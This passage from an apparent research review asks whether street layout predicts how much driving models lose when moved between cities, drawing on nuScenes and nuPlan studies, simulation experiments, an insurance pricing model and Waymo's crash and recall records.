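The researchers should score the predictions across buildings for each policy, which matters to an owner choosing where to send a robot. They should also score them across policies within each building, which matters to an owner choosing which robot to send. Finally, they should check whether adding the map to the best image-based measure reduces its error. If it doesn't, structural measures would be useful only before anyone has collected images inside the building.

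## Driving models moved between cities in recorded data and simulation

Researchers have moved learned driving models between real cities many times, so driving is a natural place to look for a link between street layout and transfer loss. Most of this work uses nuScenes and nuPlan, two public sets of recordings from the driverless-car company Motional. nuScenes covers parts of Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang et al., 2026) reports that 12,435 of the 28,130 nuScenes training samples come from three districts of Singapore (One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village) and the rest come from Boston. nuPlan adds Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. Researchers mainly use it to test planners, programs that decide where a car should go given the positions of the lanes and the other vehicles.

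Singapore is the only one of these cities where traffic keeps left, so every transfer between Singapore and an American city changes the driving side as well as the streets.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

In open-loop testing, the model receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and researchers compare that path with the one the human driver took. The displacement error is the average distance between the two paths at set times, often one, two and three seconds ahead. The collision rate is the share of proposed paths that would have hit another road user. In closed-loop testing, a simulator carries out the model's actions, so each action affects what the model encounters next.

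Open-loop error is a weak substitute for a driving test because mistakes can't accumulate. Suppose a model drifts 20 cm toward the curb every second. In a recording, each new sample puts the car back where the human driver was, so the error stays small. In a closed loop, where the model's steering moves the car, a car with 85 cm to spare on each side would leave its lane in a little over four seconds. The human's path is also only one of several good ones, so a model that waits behind a parked van gets a large error if the human drove around it.

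Results collected in *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) show that a model with a smaller error can still collide more often. AD-MLP, a simple model, extrapolates from the car's own recent motion without using the camera images. Its average error on nuScenes is 0.66 meters, compared with 0.95 for UniAD, a much larger model that uses the cameras. In the 689 test samples where the car has to turn, AD-MLP still has the smaller error (1.13 meters against 1.59), but its collision rate is about three times as high (1.40% against 0.47%).

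### From Boston to three districts of Singapore

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a planned path, on Boston alone, then tested it in each of the three Singapore districts. They also tested a version that adjusts 7,680 of its 86 million parameters as it runs, so that it becomes more confident about the objects it detects and its earlier plans better match how the car actually moved.

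| Test area | Error | Collision rate | Error, adapted | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.90 m | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.98 m | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 1.25 m | 0.47% |

The error roughly doubled in Singapore, a generalization gap of 0.45 to 0.71 meters. Without a model trained in Singapore, we can't tell how much of the increase is transfer loss and how much is due to Singapore being harder.

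The districts are more interesting to compare with one another because they are in the same country, have the same climate and drive on the same side of the road. The error is almost the same in One-North and Queenstown, but the collision rate is 4.5 times as high in One-North. Anyone predicting failures from a map would have to explain why only one of these measures of failure differs much between the two districts.

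The collision rates probably rest on a handful of cases. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples. If each of these two districts supplied 1,000 of them, rates of 0.45% and 0.10% would mean four or five collisions in one and one in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples are also only half a second apart, so the same incident can be counted several times.

Another of Fang and colleagues' tests supports this suspicion. They picked out the scenes in which vehicles strongly affected one another's movements, less than 5% of the Singapore test data. The collision rate in these scenes was 1.15%, more than twice the rate in any district, although the average error was only 0.84 meters. Other traffic may therefore matter more for collisions than the shape of the road. But the collision rate fell to 0.19% when the researchers artificially brightened the same images,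 and degrading the images is unlikely to have made the model six times safer.

Adaptation removed 10% to 36% of the extra error in Singapore. On clean images without a change of city, the same method reduced error by only about 2% on average across five models. The method adjusts a few parameters that rescale signals inside the network, and these are unlikely to hold much information about road layouts. Some of the extra error in Singapore therefore probably came from how the images looked or how the car moved.

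### Both directions, with a comparison model

Yasarla and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on nuScenes and fine-tuned each model in the new city, which gives an estimate of the transfer loss. VAD-T and SparseDrive-S are small versions of two networks that plan from camera images.

| Model and direction | Transferred | Fine-tuned in the new city | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T, Boston to Singapore | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 0.052 m, 0.167 points |
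| VAD-T, Singapore to Boston | 1.157 m, 0.224% | 1.105 m, 0.190% | 0.052 m, 0.034 points |
| SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.360 m, 0.060 points |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston | 1.014 m, 0.241% | 0.671 m, 0.122% | 0.343 m, 0.119 points |

Measured by displacement error, each model's transfer loss is nearly the same in both directions. VAD-T has a larger error after moving to Singapore and SparseDrive-S after moving to Boston, but this is because Singapore is harder for VAD-T and Boston is harder for SparseDrive-S. Each model still does worse in its harder city after fine-tuning there.

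The losses in collision rate are less symmetric. VAD-T loses about five times as much going to Singapore as going to Boston, while SparseDrive-S loses twice as much going to Boston as going to Singapore. No single table of distances between cities could rank the two directions correctly for both models, even with a separate distance for each direction. However, these collision rates are as small as the ones above, and the results don't include the spread across training runs.

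The transfer loss depends far more on the model than on the direction of the move. SparseDrive-S's loss in displacement error is about seven times VAD-T's, although both moved between the same streets. Part of the reason may be that ordinary fine-tuning hardly improved VAD-T, which makes its transfer loss look small. RoCA, Yasarla and colleagues' training method, adds a library of typical maneuvers that the network learns to match to each new scene. When they used RoCA for both the original training and the fine-tuning, VAD-T's losses rose to 0.23 meters into Singapore and 0.12 into Boston, while SparseDrive-S lost 0.30 and 0.38. So with the same maps, changing the training method changed both the size of the loss and how much it differed between directions.

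All these losses are also larger than they would be in a strict comparison, because the fine-tuned models were trained in both cities and the transferred models in only one.

Errors from different papers are hard to compare. Yasarla and colleagues report an error of 0.904 meters for SparseDrive-S moved from Boston to Singapore, lower than Fang and colleagues' figure for any of the three districts. The two groups trained the network separately and may have scored it differently. Fang and colleagues report an error for SparseDrive of 1.13 meters on clean images when they score only the end points of a plan, and about 0.6 meters elsewhere. That difference is as large as the gap between Boston and One-North.

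### Leaving out one city at a time

A leave-one-city-out test trains a model on every city but one and scores it on the city left out. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nuPlan in *To Route or to Adapt?*. They started with a planner already trained on nuPlan, added a small set of adjustable parameters, and fine-tuned these on three cities at a time. They tested each version on 50 scenes from each of the four cities and repeated the procedure three times.

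The figures below are average sideways offsets in meters. The third column averages the three versions whose fine-tuning included the city.

| Test city | Before fine-tuning | City left out | City included | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 | −0.08 |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.35 | −0.01 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.38 | 0.22 |

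Leaving a city out of training made almost no difference. Singapore had the largest offset whether or not the planner had trained there, and leaving it out increased the offset by 0.22 meters, well within the variation between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.78 meters). There are three reasons to be cautious about concluding from this that Singapore is difficult but not novel.

The offset is the greatest sideways distance, over eight seconds, between the planned path and a straight line along the lane where the car started. A car that correctly turns a corner and drives on for 30 meters has an offset of about 30 meters, so the offset doesn't measure error. Singapore's high figure may mean that more of its 50 scenes contain turns. The spread between scenes fits this explanation. In one set of runs, the planner's average offset in Singapore before fine-tuning was 8.55 meters with a standard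 deviation of 10.09, and the standard deviation exceeded the average for every planner in every city. That would happen if most scenes were nearly straight and a few had sharp turns.

Li and colleagues also withheld each city only from the fine-tuning. The original planner had already trained on nuPlan, so it may have seen data from Singapore before.

Finally, a smaller offset didn't mean better driving. Fine-tuning on the three American cities reduced the offset in Singapore by 35%. But when Li and colleagues ran the planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator, the overall score in Singapore fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying within the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The fine-tuned planners did worse than the original in all four cities, significantly so in three. In a separate experiment, one adaptation method reached a low offset by moving only 12 meters in eight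 seconds.

### Letting the models drive

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in a closed loop. The policies receive the positions of lanes, road edges and other vehicles within 100 meters instead of camera images, so differences in weather, lighting or buildings can't affect them. Each simulated run lasts nine seconds, continues after any collision, and succeeds if the vehicle comes within 2 meters of its goal.

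The NOMAD paper trained one imitation policy on 3,200 recorded scenarios from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore. Its own method, NOMAD, needs no recordings of human driving in the new city. It starts with the Boston policy and places many copies of it on Singapore's map, where a simple program chooses their starting points and goals. The copies then train together. Each earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from dropping actions to which the Boston policy gave a high probability, which keeps its driving fairly humanlike. Training ran for a billion steps.

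| Policy, tested in Singapore | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation, trained in Boston | 42.3% |
| Imitation, trained in Singapore | 55.5% |
| Recorded human driving, rounded to the simulator's set of moves | 88.3% |
| NOMAD, at various stages of training | 87.3–94.3% |

The two imitation policies had the same design and the same number of examples, so the transfer loss is the difference between their success rates, 55.5% − 42.3% = 13.2 points. The local policy still failed in 44.5% of runs, which suggests that most of the Boston policy's failures are due to the difficulty of the scenes. But difficulty depends on how much training an agent gets, and NOMAD's results show that these scenes aren't hard for a policy with enough practice. The Boston policy's success rate is 52 points lower than that of the best NOMAD policy.

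That comparison is unfair to the Boston policy, which never had a billion steps of practice, so Wang and colleagues also gave it the same kind of practice on Boston's streets. Its success in Singapore improved but leveled off well below NOMAD's. The substantial transfer loss that remained is the clearest evidence among these studies that a model can lose competence because a city differs from the one it trained in, and the cause can't be how the city looks.

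NOMAD is a way of training locally, so it provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar streets. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from the One-North district, so the researchers trained and tested NOMAD on the same road network.

The transferred imitation policies failed differently in the two directions. The table gives the percentage of all runs that failed in each way, and a run can count as both leaving the road and a collision.

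| Direction | All failures | Left the road | Collision | Ran out of time only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 57.7% | 36.0% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Singapore to Boston | 63.3% | 26.9% | 11.2% | 33.3% |

After practice on the Singapore map, NOMAD left the road in only 0.9% of runs there, although this is the kind of failure one would expect from unfamiliar road shapes. Collisions were almost three times as common when moving to Boston as when moving to Singapore, but heavier traffic could be the reason rather than the streets. The distributions that Wang and colleagues fitted to the recordings imply an average of about 0.81 vehicles per kilometer of lane in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore.

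### What changed besides the roads

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston, where traffic keeps right. One vehicle drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the run, three of the four vehicles had collided and none had reached its goal. After NOMAD's practice in Boston, all four kept right and reached their goals. The usual structural measures would not have predicted the original failure because they ignore the difference between left and right.

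All three transfers that Wang and colleagues report in detail, from Boston to Singapore and from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, are between cities that drive on opposite sides of the road. The 13-point loss therefore combines the effects of driving side and layout. Comparing Singapore with a mirrored copy can separate the two. Wang and colleagues made such a copy by flipping each scene so that traffic keeps right. Nothing else about the roads changes, so any difference in a policy's success between the original and the copy must come from the driving side. Any loss a Boston policy still has on the mirrored copy could come from the layout or other drivers' behavior, but not from the driving side.

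For models that use cameras, appearance is another possible cause. Qian and colleagues tested this by changing how Singapore's streets look without changing their shape. Their program, CityGen, takes a recorded Singapore scene and draws the outlines of its lanes and vehicles as each camera would see them. An image generator then fills in the outlines in the style of Boston, using descriptions from unlabeled Boston video. They trained models on these images and then on the real Singapore recordings, and tested them in Boston. In the results below, detection is a standard score for finding objects and segmentation is the mean intersection over union, both in percent.

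| Training data | Detection | Segmentation | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |
| Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore, plus scenes in Boston style | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Singapore, plus scenes in Singapore style | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.169 m | 0.436% |

Training only on Singapore reduced the segmentation score by 43% but raised the planning error by just 20%, perhaps because following the lane is usually right even when the model misreads the scene. Restyling the training scenes to look like Boston removed about 35% of the increase in planning error. Generated scenes in Singapore style made that error worse, so the benefit came from Boston's appearance and not merely from having more images. But the restyled scenes keep the original lanes and junctions, so any novelty measure based on the road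 network would give Boston the same score before and after restyling.

The remaining 65% should not be attributed to road structure, because the cars in the restyled scenes still drive on the left, generated images are imperfect, and the model trained on both cities had more than twice as much data. The collision rates are again hard to trust, because CityGen's is lower than that of the model trained on both cities, and it fell further, to 0.333%, when the researchers removed half of the real training data.

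Differences between cameras are probably a minor factor in nuScenes, because the cars that recorded it were the same model and had the same sensor layout in both cities. Signs, vegetation, weather and time of day could all affect the models that use images. Local driving habits could affect every model here, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found significant differences in behavior between nuPlan's cities.

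| Study | Input | Possible causes besides road layout | Comparison in the new city | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Cameras | Side, appearance, weather, traffic | None | Open loop |
| Yasarla and colleagues | Cameras | Side, appearance, weather, traffic | Fine-tuned model | Open loop |
| Qian and colleagues | Cameras | The same, plus amount of data | Model trained on both cities | Open loop |
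| Li and colleagues, nuPlan | Map and vehicles | Side (for Singapore), traffic | Fine-tuning that included the city | Both |
| Wang and colleagues | Map and vehicles | Side, traffic | Locally trained model | Closed loop |

### Has anyone related the loss to the road network?

None of these five studies fits a model that predicts transfer loss from measures of the road network. Such a model would be of little use with whole cities as data points, because nuScenes has only two cities and nuPlan four. Across four cities, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Published measures of whole cities would also include streets outside the driving data, since nuPlan's Singapore data covers a single district.

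Li and colleagues come closest in another experiment, which used maps from Japan. Their planner has four interchangeable sets of parameters, called experts, each trained in a different area: two university campuses, a suburb and a test site. They tried all four on unfamiliar maps of a research campus, a suburban district and an open park. This setup removes most of the confounds above, because the planner doesn't use images, traffic keeps left throughout Japan, and the test scenes contain no other vehicles.

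The researchers then tested whether features of a scene could predict which expert would have the smallest offset there. The features included the number of lanes, their average curvature and length, and how widely they spread. On pools of 24 and 104 scenes, the predictions were no better than always choosing the expert that was most often best. A richer set of 38 features was enough to distinguish the four training areas perfectly, but predictions based on it identified the best expert for only 25% of the new scenes, the same as choosing at random.

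This result is discouraging for structural measures, but it is weak evidence because even choosing the best expert for every scene would have reduced the average offset only from 16.0 to 15.2 meters. One expert, trained in Nagoya, was the best single choice on all three maps. Its training area was also the nearest, so Li and colleagues checked two more places. Beside the suburban training area, the local expert did 1.4 meters worse than the Nagoya expert, and in a dense urban district, the nearest expert was the worst of the four. In terms of Zhou and colleagues' four-part formula, each policy's quality seems to have mattered more here than its match with the new place.

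A more informative analysis could use individual scenes, and it would require no new recordings. Yasarla and colleagues' transferred and fine-tuned models can both run on every test scene, so subtracting the fine-tuned model's error from the transferred model's gives a transfer loss for each scene. Researchers could then test whether this loss grows with the sharpness of the bend or the number of lanes, fitting the relationship on some districts and checking it on others. Scenes from the same drive resemble one another, so there would be far fewer independent data points than scenes.

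### Roads that researchers reshape

In simulation, researchers can change the shape of a road without changing anything else. DeepHyperion, a tool that Tahereh Zohdinasab and colleagues published in 2021, does this to test a neural network that keeps a car in its lane. It sorts simulated roads into a grid by features such as the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest one. It then repeatedly alters the roads and keeps the road in each cell that brings the car closest to leaving its lane. The finished grid shows which combinations of features can cause failure.

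Such a map comes close to what a structural predictor needs, but it shows where failures are possible, not how often they would occur on ordinary roads. Some of DeepHyperion's features, such as how much the steering varies, describe the car's behavior, so nobody can calculate them before running the agent. Testing one network also can't show whether a sharp bend is hard for every agent or only unfamiliar to this one.

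Developers often assume that more varied roads will provoke more varied behavior and so reveal more failures. In a 2022 registered report, *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, Stefan Klikovits and colleagues planned to test this by comparing 47 measures of road diversity, using more than 97,000 simulated roads and two driving agents. A registered report sets out a study's questions and methods before the results are known, so this one provides no evidence either way.

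Reshaping roads can also reveal weaknesses in trajectory predictors, which forecast where nearby vehicles will go. In the 2022 paper *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Works, but Not Everywhere*, Mohammadhossein Bahari and colleagues took recorded scenes and bent the road ahead into a smooth turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. They slowed the vehicle where necessary so that it could follow the new road. The predictors almost never forecast that a vehicle would leave the original roads, but in more than 60% of the scenes, the researchers found a new road shape that led to an off-road forecast. This is a worst-case figure, because the method searches for shapes that cause failure. The recorded surroundings were otherwise unchanged, so road shape was the main cause. When the researchers also trained the predictors on altered roads, off-road forecasts fell by 30% to 40%, which suggests that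 unfamiliarity accounted for part of the problem.

Li and colleagues also trained their planner on altered roads, rotating lanes by up to 45 degrees, bending them by up to 3 meters and sometimes removing one of their edges. All four of the planner's training areas had pairs of lanes running in opposite directions, unlike the open park, where its offset was by far the largest. With only the shared part of the planner running, training on altered roads reduced the average offset in the park from 46.3 to 21.4 meters, without using any data from the park. Rotation seemed to help most, since the offset was 33.1 meters without it.

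These results fit the idea that variety in road shape prepares a planner for unfamiliar layouts, but the evidence is weak. The 21.4 figure comes from a single training run, while three runs without removing lane edges ranged from 18.3 to 44.1. The researchers used the same sideways offset as in their nuPlan test, so a smaller number may not mean better driving. Before this training, the planner's usual plans covered an average of 164 meters in eight seconds, or about 74 kilometers per hour, which is implausibly fast for a campus or a park.

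## Evidence from driverless cars in service

Unlike recorded drives and simulations, driverless taxis can show how one company's software performs on many real street networks. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

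Waymo maps a city and tests its cars there before they carry passengers, so its service is not an example of zero-shot transfer. It also limits the roads and conditions its cars will handle, which engineers call the operational design domain. Keeping cars off streets where they would fail reduces the number of failures, so Waymo's record probably understates how much worse an unprepared car would drive in a new city.

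### Learning how similar two cities are

An insurer that covers driverless cars in a new city has to set a price before the cars have driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, asked whether crash records from similar cities could help. The paper uses records of 648 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The records come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

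Insurers usually blend a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities. The weight on the city's own rate is

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the number of miles driven there and K depends on how much rates vary within and between cities. In Jang's data, K works out at about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half only after that much driving. Austin had an estimated 7.3 million miles and a rate of 10.15 crashes per million, and the average was 5.59. Its own rate gets a weight of about 12%, and the blended estimate is 6.1. A new city has no miles, so it simply gets the average, whatever its streets are like. Jang's method lets the estimate lean toward similar cities instead.

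To measure similarity, Jang divided seven cities (the four above plus Boston, Denver and Miami) into 5,239 small hexagons. The description of each hexagon includes:

- the length of each type of road, the number of intersections, the share with traffic signals, the average length of road segments and a measure of betweenness
- population density, land use and how residents travel to work
- past crashes involving human drivers.

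A neural network converts each description into 32 numbers. During training, it learns to place a hexagon close to others with a human crash rate within 10% of its own, and far from the rest. A city's position is the average of its hexagons' positions, and the kernel described earlier turns the distance between two cities into a similarity score. Jang scaled the kernel so that the median pair of cities would have a similarity of 0.5. The driverless cars' results therefore did not affect which cities count as similar.

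The crash model then estimates λ, the number of crashes per million miles:

ln λ = β₀ + x·β + α + γ + δ

Here x contains six measures: the share of arterial roads, the density of intersections, the share of intersections with signals, rain, fog and night driving. The city effect α covers whatever else makes a city better or worse, γ is the effect of the software version, and δ allows for a version doing unusually well or badly in a particular city. The similarity between cities affects predictions only through α. Suppose Phoenix were the only city with data, and its α were known exactly. Austin and Phoenix have a similarity of 0.91, so the model's estimate of Austin's α would be 0.91 times Phoenix's, and the variance of that estimate would fall by 0.91², or 83%.

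The raw crash rates don't seem to justify that much confidence in a similarity score. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, San Francisco 6.98, Los Angeles 7.23 and Austin 10.15. The rates in Austin and Phoenix differ most, by a factor of 3.5.

### Leaving out one city

Jang tested the method by leaving out one city at a time and having the model predict the number of crashes there. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual number, so a score closer to zero is better. The model in the middle column treats the cities as interchangeable, which means one city's α provides no information about another's.

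| City left out | One rate for all cities | Interchangeable cities | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −16.99 | −6.63 | −6.95 |
| Phoenix | −86.94 | −5.78 | −5.95 |
| Los Angeles | −13.36 | −7.62 | −7.43 |
| Austin | −15.87 | −8.16 | −9.84 |
| Total | −133.16 | −28.19 | −30.17 |

Allowing cities to differ helped a great deal, but adding information about which cities were similar didn't help further. The model with interchangeable cities gave the actual results about seven times the probability that the similarity model did (e^1.98 ≈ 7.2). Two simpler measures of similarity, the ordinary distance between the cities' features (−30.23) and human crash rates alone (−29.57), did no better. Jang notes that the ranking of these four models changed when the fitting started from different random numbers, so the results don't clearly show that the similarity model is worse.

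None of the models predicted well. The best score for Austin, −8.16, means the model gave the city's actual total of 74 crashes a probability of about 1 in 3,500. A model using Austin's true crash rate would have given that exact total a probability of about 1 in 22.

The similarity model also had little variation left to explain. Its estimates of α for the four cities ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, which corresponds to a difference in crash rates of about 12%, while the raw rates differed by a factor of 3.5. The other terms accounted for nearly all the variation between cities. This can easily happen by chance with six measures and only four cities, and none of the six coefficients was more than two standard deviations from zero.

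Three of those six measures describe the roads, and the model that treats cities as interchangeable includes them too. The comparison therefore tests only whether learned similarity adds anything once the road measures are included. To test whether the roads themselves matter, Jang would have to remove those three measures and see whether the predictions got worse.

Jang argues that four cities are too few to draw a conclusion and supports this with a simulation. If the city effects followed the learned similarity, the similarity model would typically have beaten the interchangeable one by about 1.65 points with this many crashes, but it would have shown no advantage in about a quarter of simulated trials. The actual result, a deficit of 1.98 points, is on the low side even allowing for that variation. In another simulation, with 40 crashes per city, about twelve cities were enough for the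 learned similarity to beat the ordinary distance in 80% of trials. That is a modest standard, since two equally good measures would each win half the time. Both simulations assume that the learned similarity is correct, which is still in doubt.

Waymo serves more than twelve cities, but it reports mileage for only five on its safety page. The test Jang describes could become possible once the company adds mileage for the others.

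### Mileage and the software term

NHTSA's reports don't include mileage, so Jang had to estimate it by dividing Waymo's total for the period among the cities according to each city's share of all the miles driven up to December 2025. Because Waymo had operated in Phoenix for years and had only recently expanded in Austin, this method assigns too many of the period's miles to Phoenix and too few to Austin.

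Published figures show that the error is large. Waymo had driven 3.22 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to the trade site EVMagz, and 10.72 million by the end of that year, according to Waymo. That is 7.5 million miles in six months, more than the 7.29 million that Jang assumed for the whole study period. Subtracting the June 2025 mileage from Waymo's figures for March 2026 gives a better estimate for every city.

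| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Crashes per million | Published miles, July 2025 to March 2026 | Crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 34.2 | 3.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 37.2 | 6.8 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

The rates in the last column are somewhat too high, because the crashes cover up to two more months than the miles do. Austin's rate is now 1.5 times Phoenix's instead of 3.5 times, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.0, and San Francisco has the highest rate. The two cities with a similarity of 0.91 still differ, but no longer by enough to make the score look implausible.

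The mistake also affects the leave-one-city-out test. Austin accounts for 1.68 of the 1.98 points by which the similarity model fell behind. If the model predicted that Austin would resemble Phoenix, it was penalized for a difference that came mostly from the mileage error. The test is therefore weak evidence for or against using similarity. Rerunning it with the published mileage would be easy.

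A second problem is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out γ, the effect of the software version, which makes the forecasts too low. The formula includes only β₀, the six measures and the city effect. Its median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, although none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, γ is 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6. Including γ raises the forecasts to roughly 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the range of the existing cities.

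That software effect is suspiciously large. If it is real, the main version crashes about 14 times as often per mile as the version before it. Public data doesn't include each version's mileage, so the effect may come from how the miles were divided between versions.

Waymo has since opened in Denver, so researchers can now check Jang's forecast for the city. If the true rate is about 6 per million miles, the published figure of 0.98 will look wrong after the first one or two million miles.

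### What the crash counts include

The similarity score was also trained on crashes by human drivers, which are a poor match for driverless cars. Jang took the crash rates from a federal database of fatal crashes, many of which involve alcohol, speeding or missing seat belts. Two neighborhoods can have the same number of deaths for reasons that don't apply to a car that is never driven drunk and obeys the speed limit. Jang acknowledges that the score may miss hazards specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones or emergency vehicles.

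Many of the crashes weren't the driverless car's fault. Operators must report any crash while the system is driving, even when another car hits a stationary taxi. Jang compares the overall crash rate with an earlier count of insurance claims against Waymo, about 0.43 per million miles, or one claim for every 13 reported crashes. According to Waymo, 41% of its reported collisions changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mile per hour.

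Waymo's cars also have few collisions at intersections, the type of crash that street layout seems most likely to affect. Over 271 million miles, they were in 15 intersection collisions with other vehicles that injured someone, where human drivers would have had about 404. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury collisions, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they probably depend more on traffic and on how closely other people follow than on the angle at which streets meet.

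### Comparison with local human drivers

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same city is one way to account for how hard the city is to drive in. Waymo publishes this comparison and weights the human figures toward the areas where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes through June 2026 in which anyone was injured.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
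|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human rate varies by a factor of 3.4 between cities, and Waymo's by a factor of only 1.7. The two rates are weakly correlated across the five cities, at about 0.28, and with five points the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant. Places that are dangerous for people are apparently much less dangerous for Waymo's cars. This is another reason to doubt a similarity score based on human crashes.

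It also makes the last column hard to interpret. San Francisco has the largest reduction mainly because people there crash so often, and Phoenix has one of the smallest even though Waymo's own rate there is the second lowest. Dividing by the human rate adjusts for how hard a city is for human drivers, which isn't the same as how hard it is for the software. Measuring transfer loss would require a separate version of the software for each city, developed only in that city, and no company has a reason to build these. The human rates also include the same correction for unreported crashes everywhere, although Waymo notes that reporting may vary by location.

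Austin had the highest rate in Jang's data but has the lowest here. The corrected mileage explains part of this, and Jang counted all reported crashes while this table counts only those with injuries. Chance is also involved. Multiplying the rates by the miles gives about 52 injury crashes in Phoenix, 55 in San Francisco, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If the true rate were the same in all five cities, differences this large would arise about 19% of the time. Three months earlier, Austin's rate was 0.70, the same as San Francisco's. It fell because the cars drove another 5.3 million miles there, apparently without another injury crash.

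For the crashes that matter most, the published totals don't establish that Waymo's cars do worse in some of these cities than in others, so a structural measure has no clear difference to predict. Four of the five cities appear in Boeing's list, and their order index, which is based on orientation entropy, has a correlation of −0.67 with Waymo's injury rate. The more grid-like cities tend to have lower rates, but with only four cities the correlation is far from significant. The index correlates slightly more strongly with the human rate (−0.77), so any effect could simply be that some cities are harder to drive in, for people as well as for Waymo's cars.

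Austin also stood out in an independent study. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but in Austin their rate was higher than that of human drivers. The Austin result must rest on a small fraction of the 50 million miles, because Waymo had driven only 3.22 million miles there by mid-2025, six months after the study period ended. It is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars do worse in an unfamiliar city and then improve as the company gains experience there.

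Waymo points to Atlanta as evidence that its safety carries over to new places. By March 2026, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there with 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. That reduction is too large to be chance, although it rests on only about five crashes. Waymo also says its cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while a typical driver would average about 1.2 over the same distance. However, such a driver would also have none about 30% of the time.

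### How Waymo expands, and what has gone wrong

Waymo approves each software release under its Safety Framework. It supports the decision with a safety case, a formal argument, backed by test results, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. The company uses crash statistics as a later check on this process, and says good results build confidence that the process will also work in new areas. This argument is reasonable for new cities in general, but it can't be used to predict which new city is likely to be hard.

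Service areas also keep changing within cities. In late 2026, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. A city's crash rate therefore covers different streets each year, and anyone comparing it with a map would need the service boundary for the same period.

Recall reports give more detail than crash rates about why the cars fail. NHTSA publishes the reports on its website, but Waymo writes them, so the causes they give are the company's own account.

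The failure most closely related to permanent layout happened in an alley in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* describes a car that hit a wooden utility pole there in May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that in the recall Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added a hard road edge beside them to the map. The missing edge was a fault in how the map represented the layout, but no measure of Phoenix's street network would have identified it, because it concerned only a strip of ground next to a single alley.

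Temporary changes to road layout led to a larger recall in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo attributed the problem to software that failed to recognize the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and improved how it identifies planned closures in advance.

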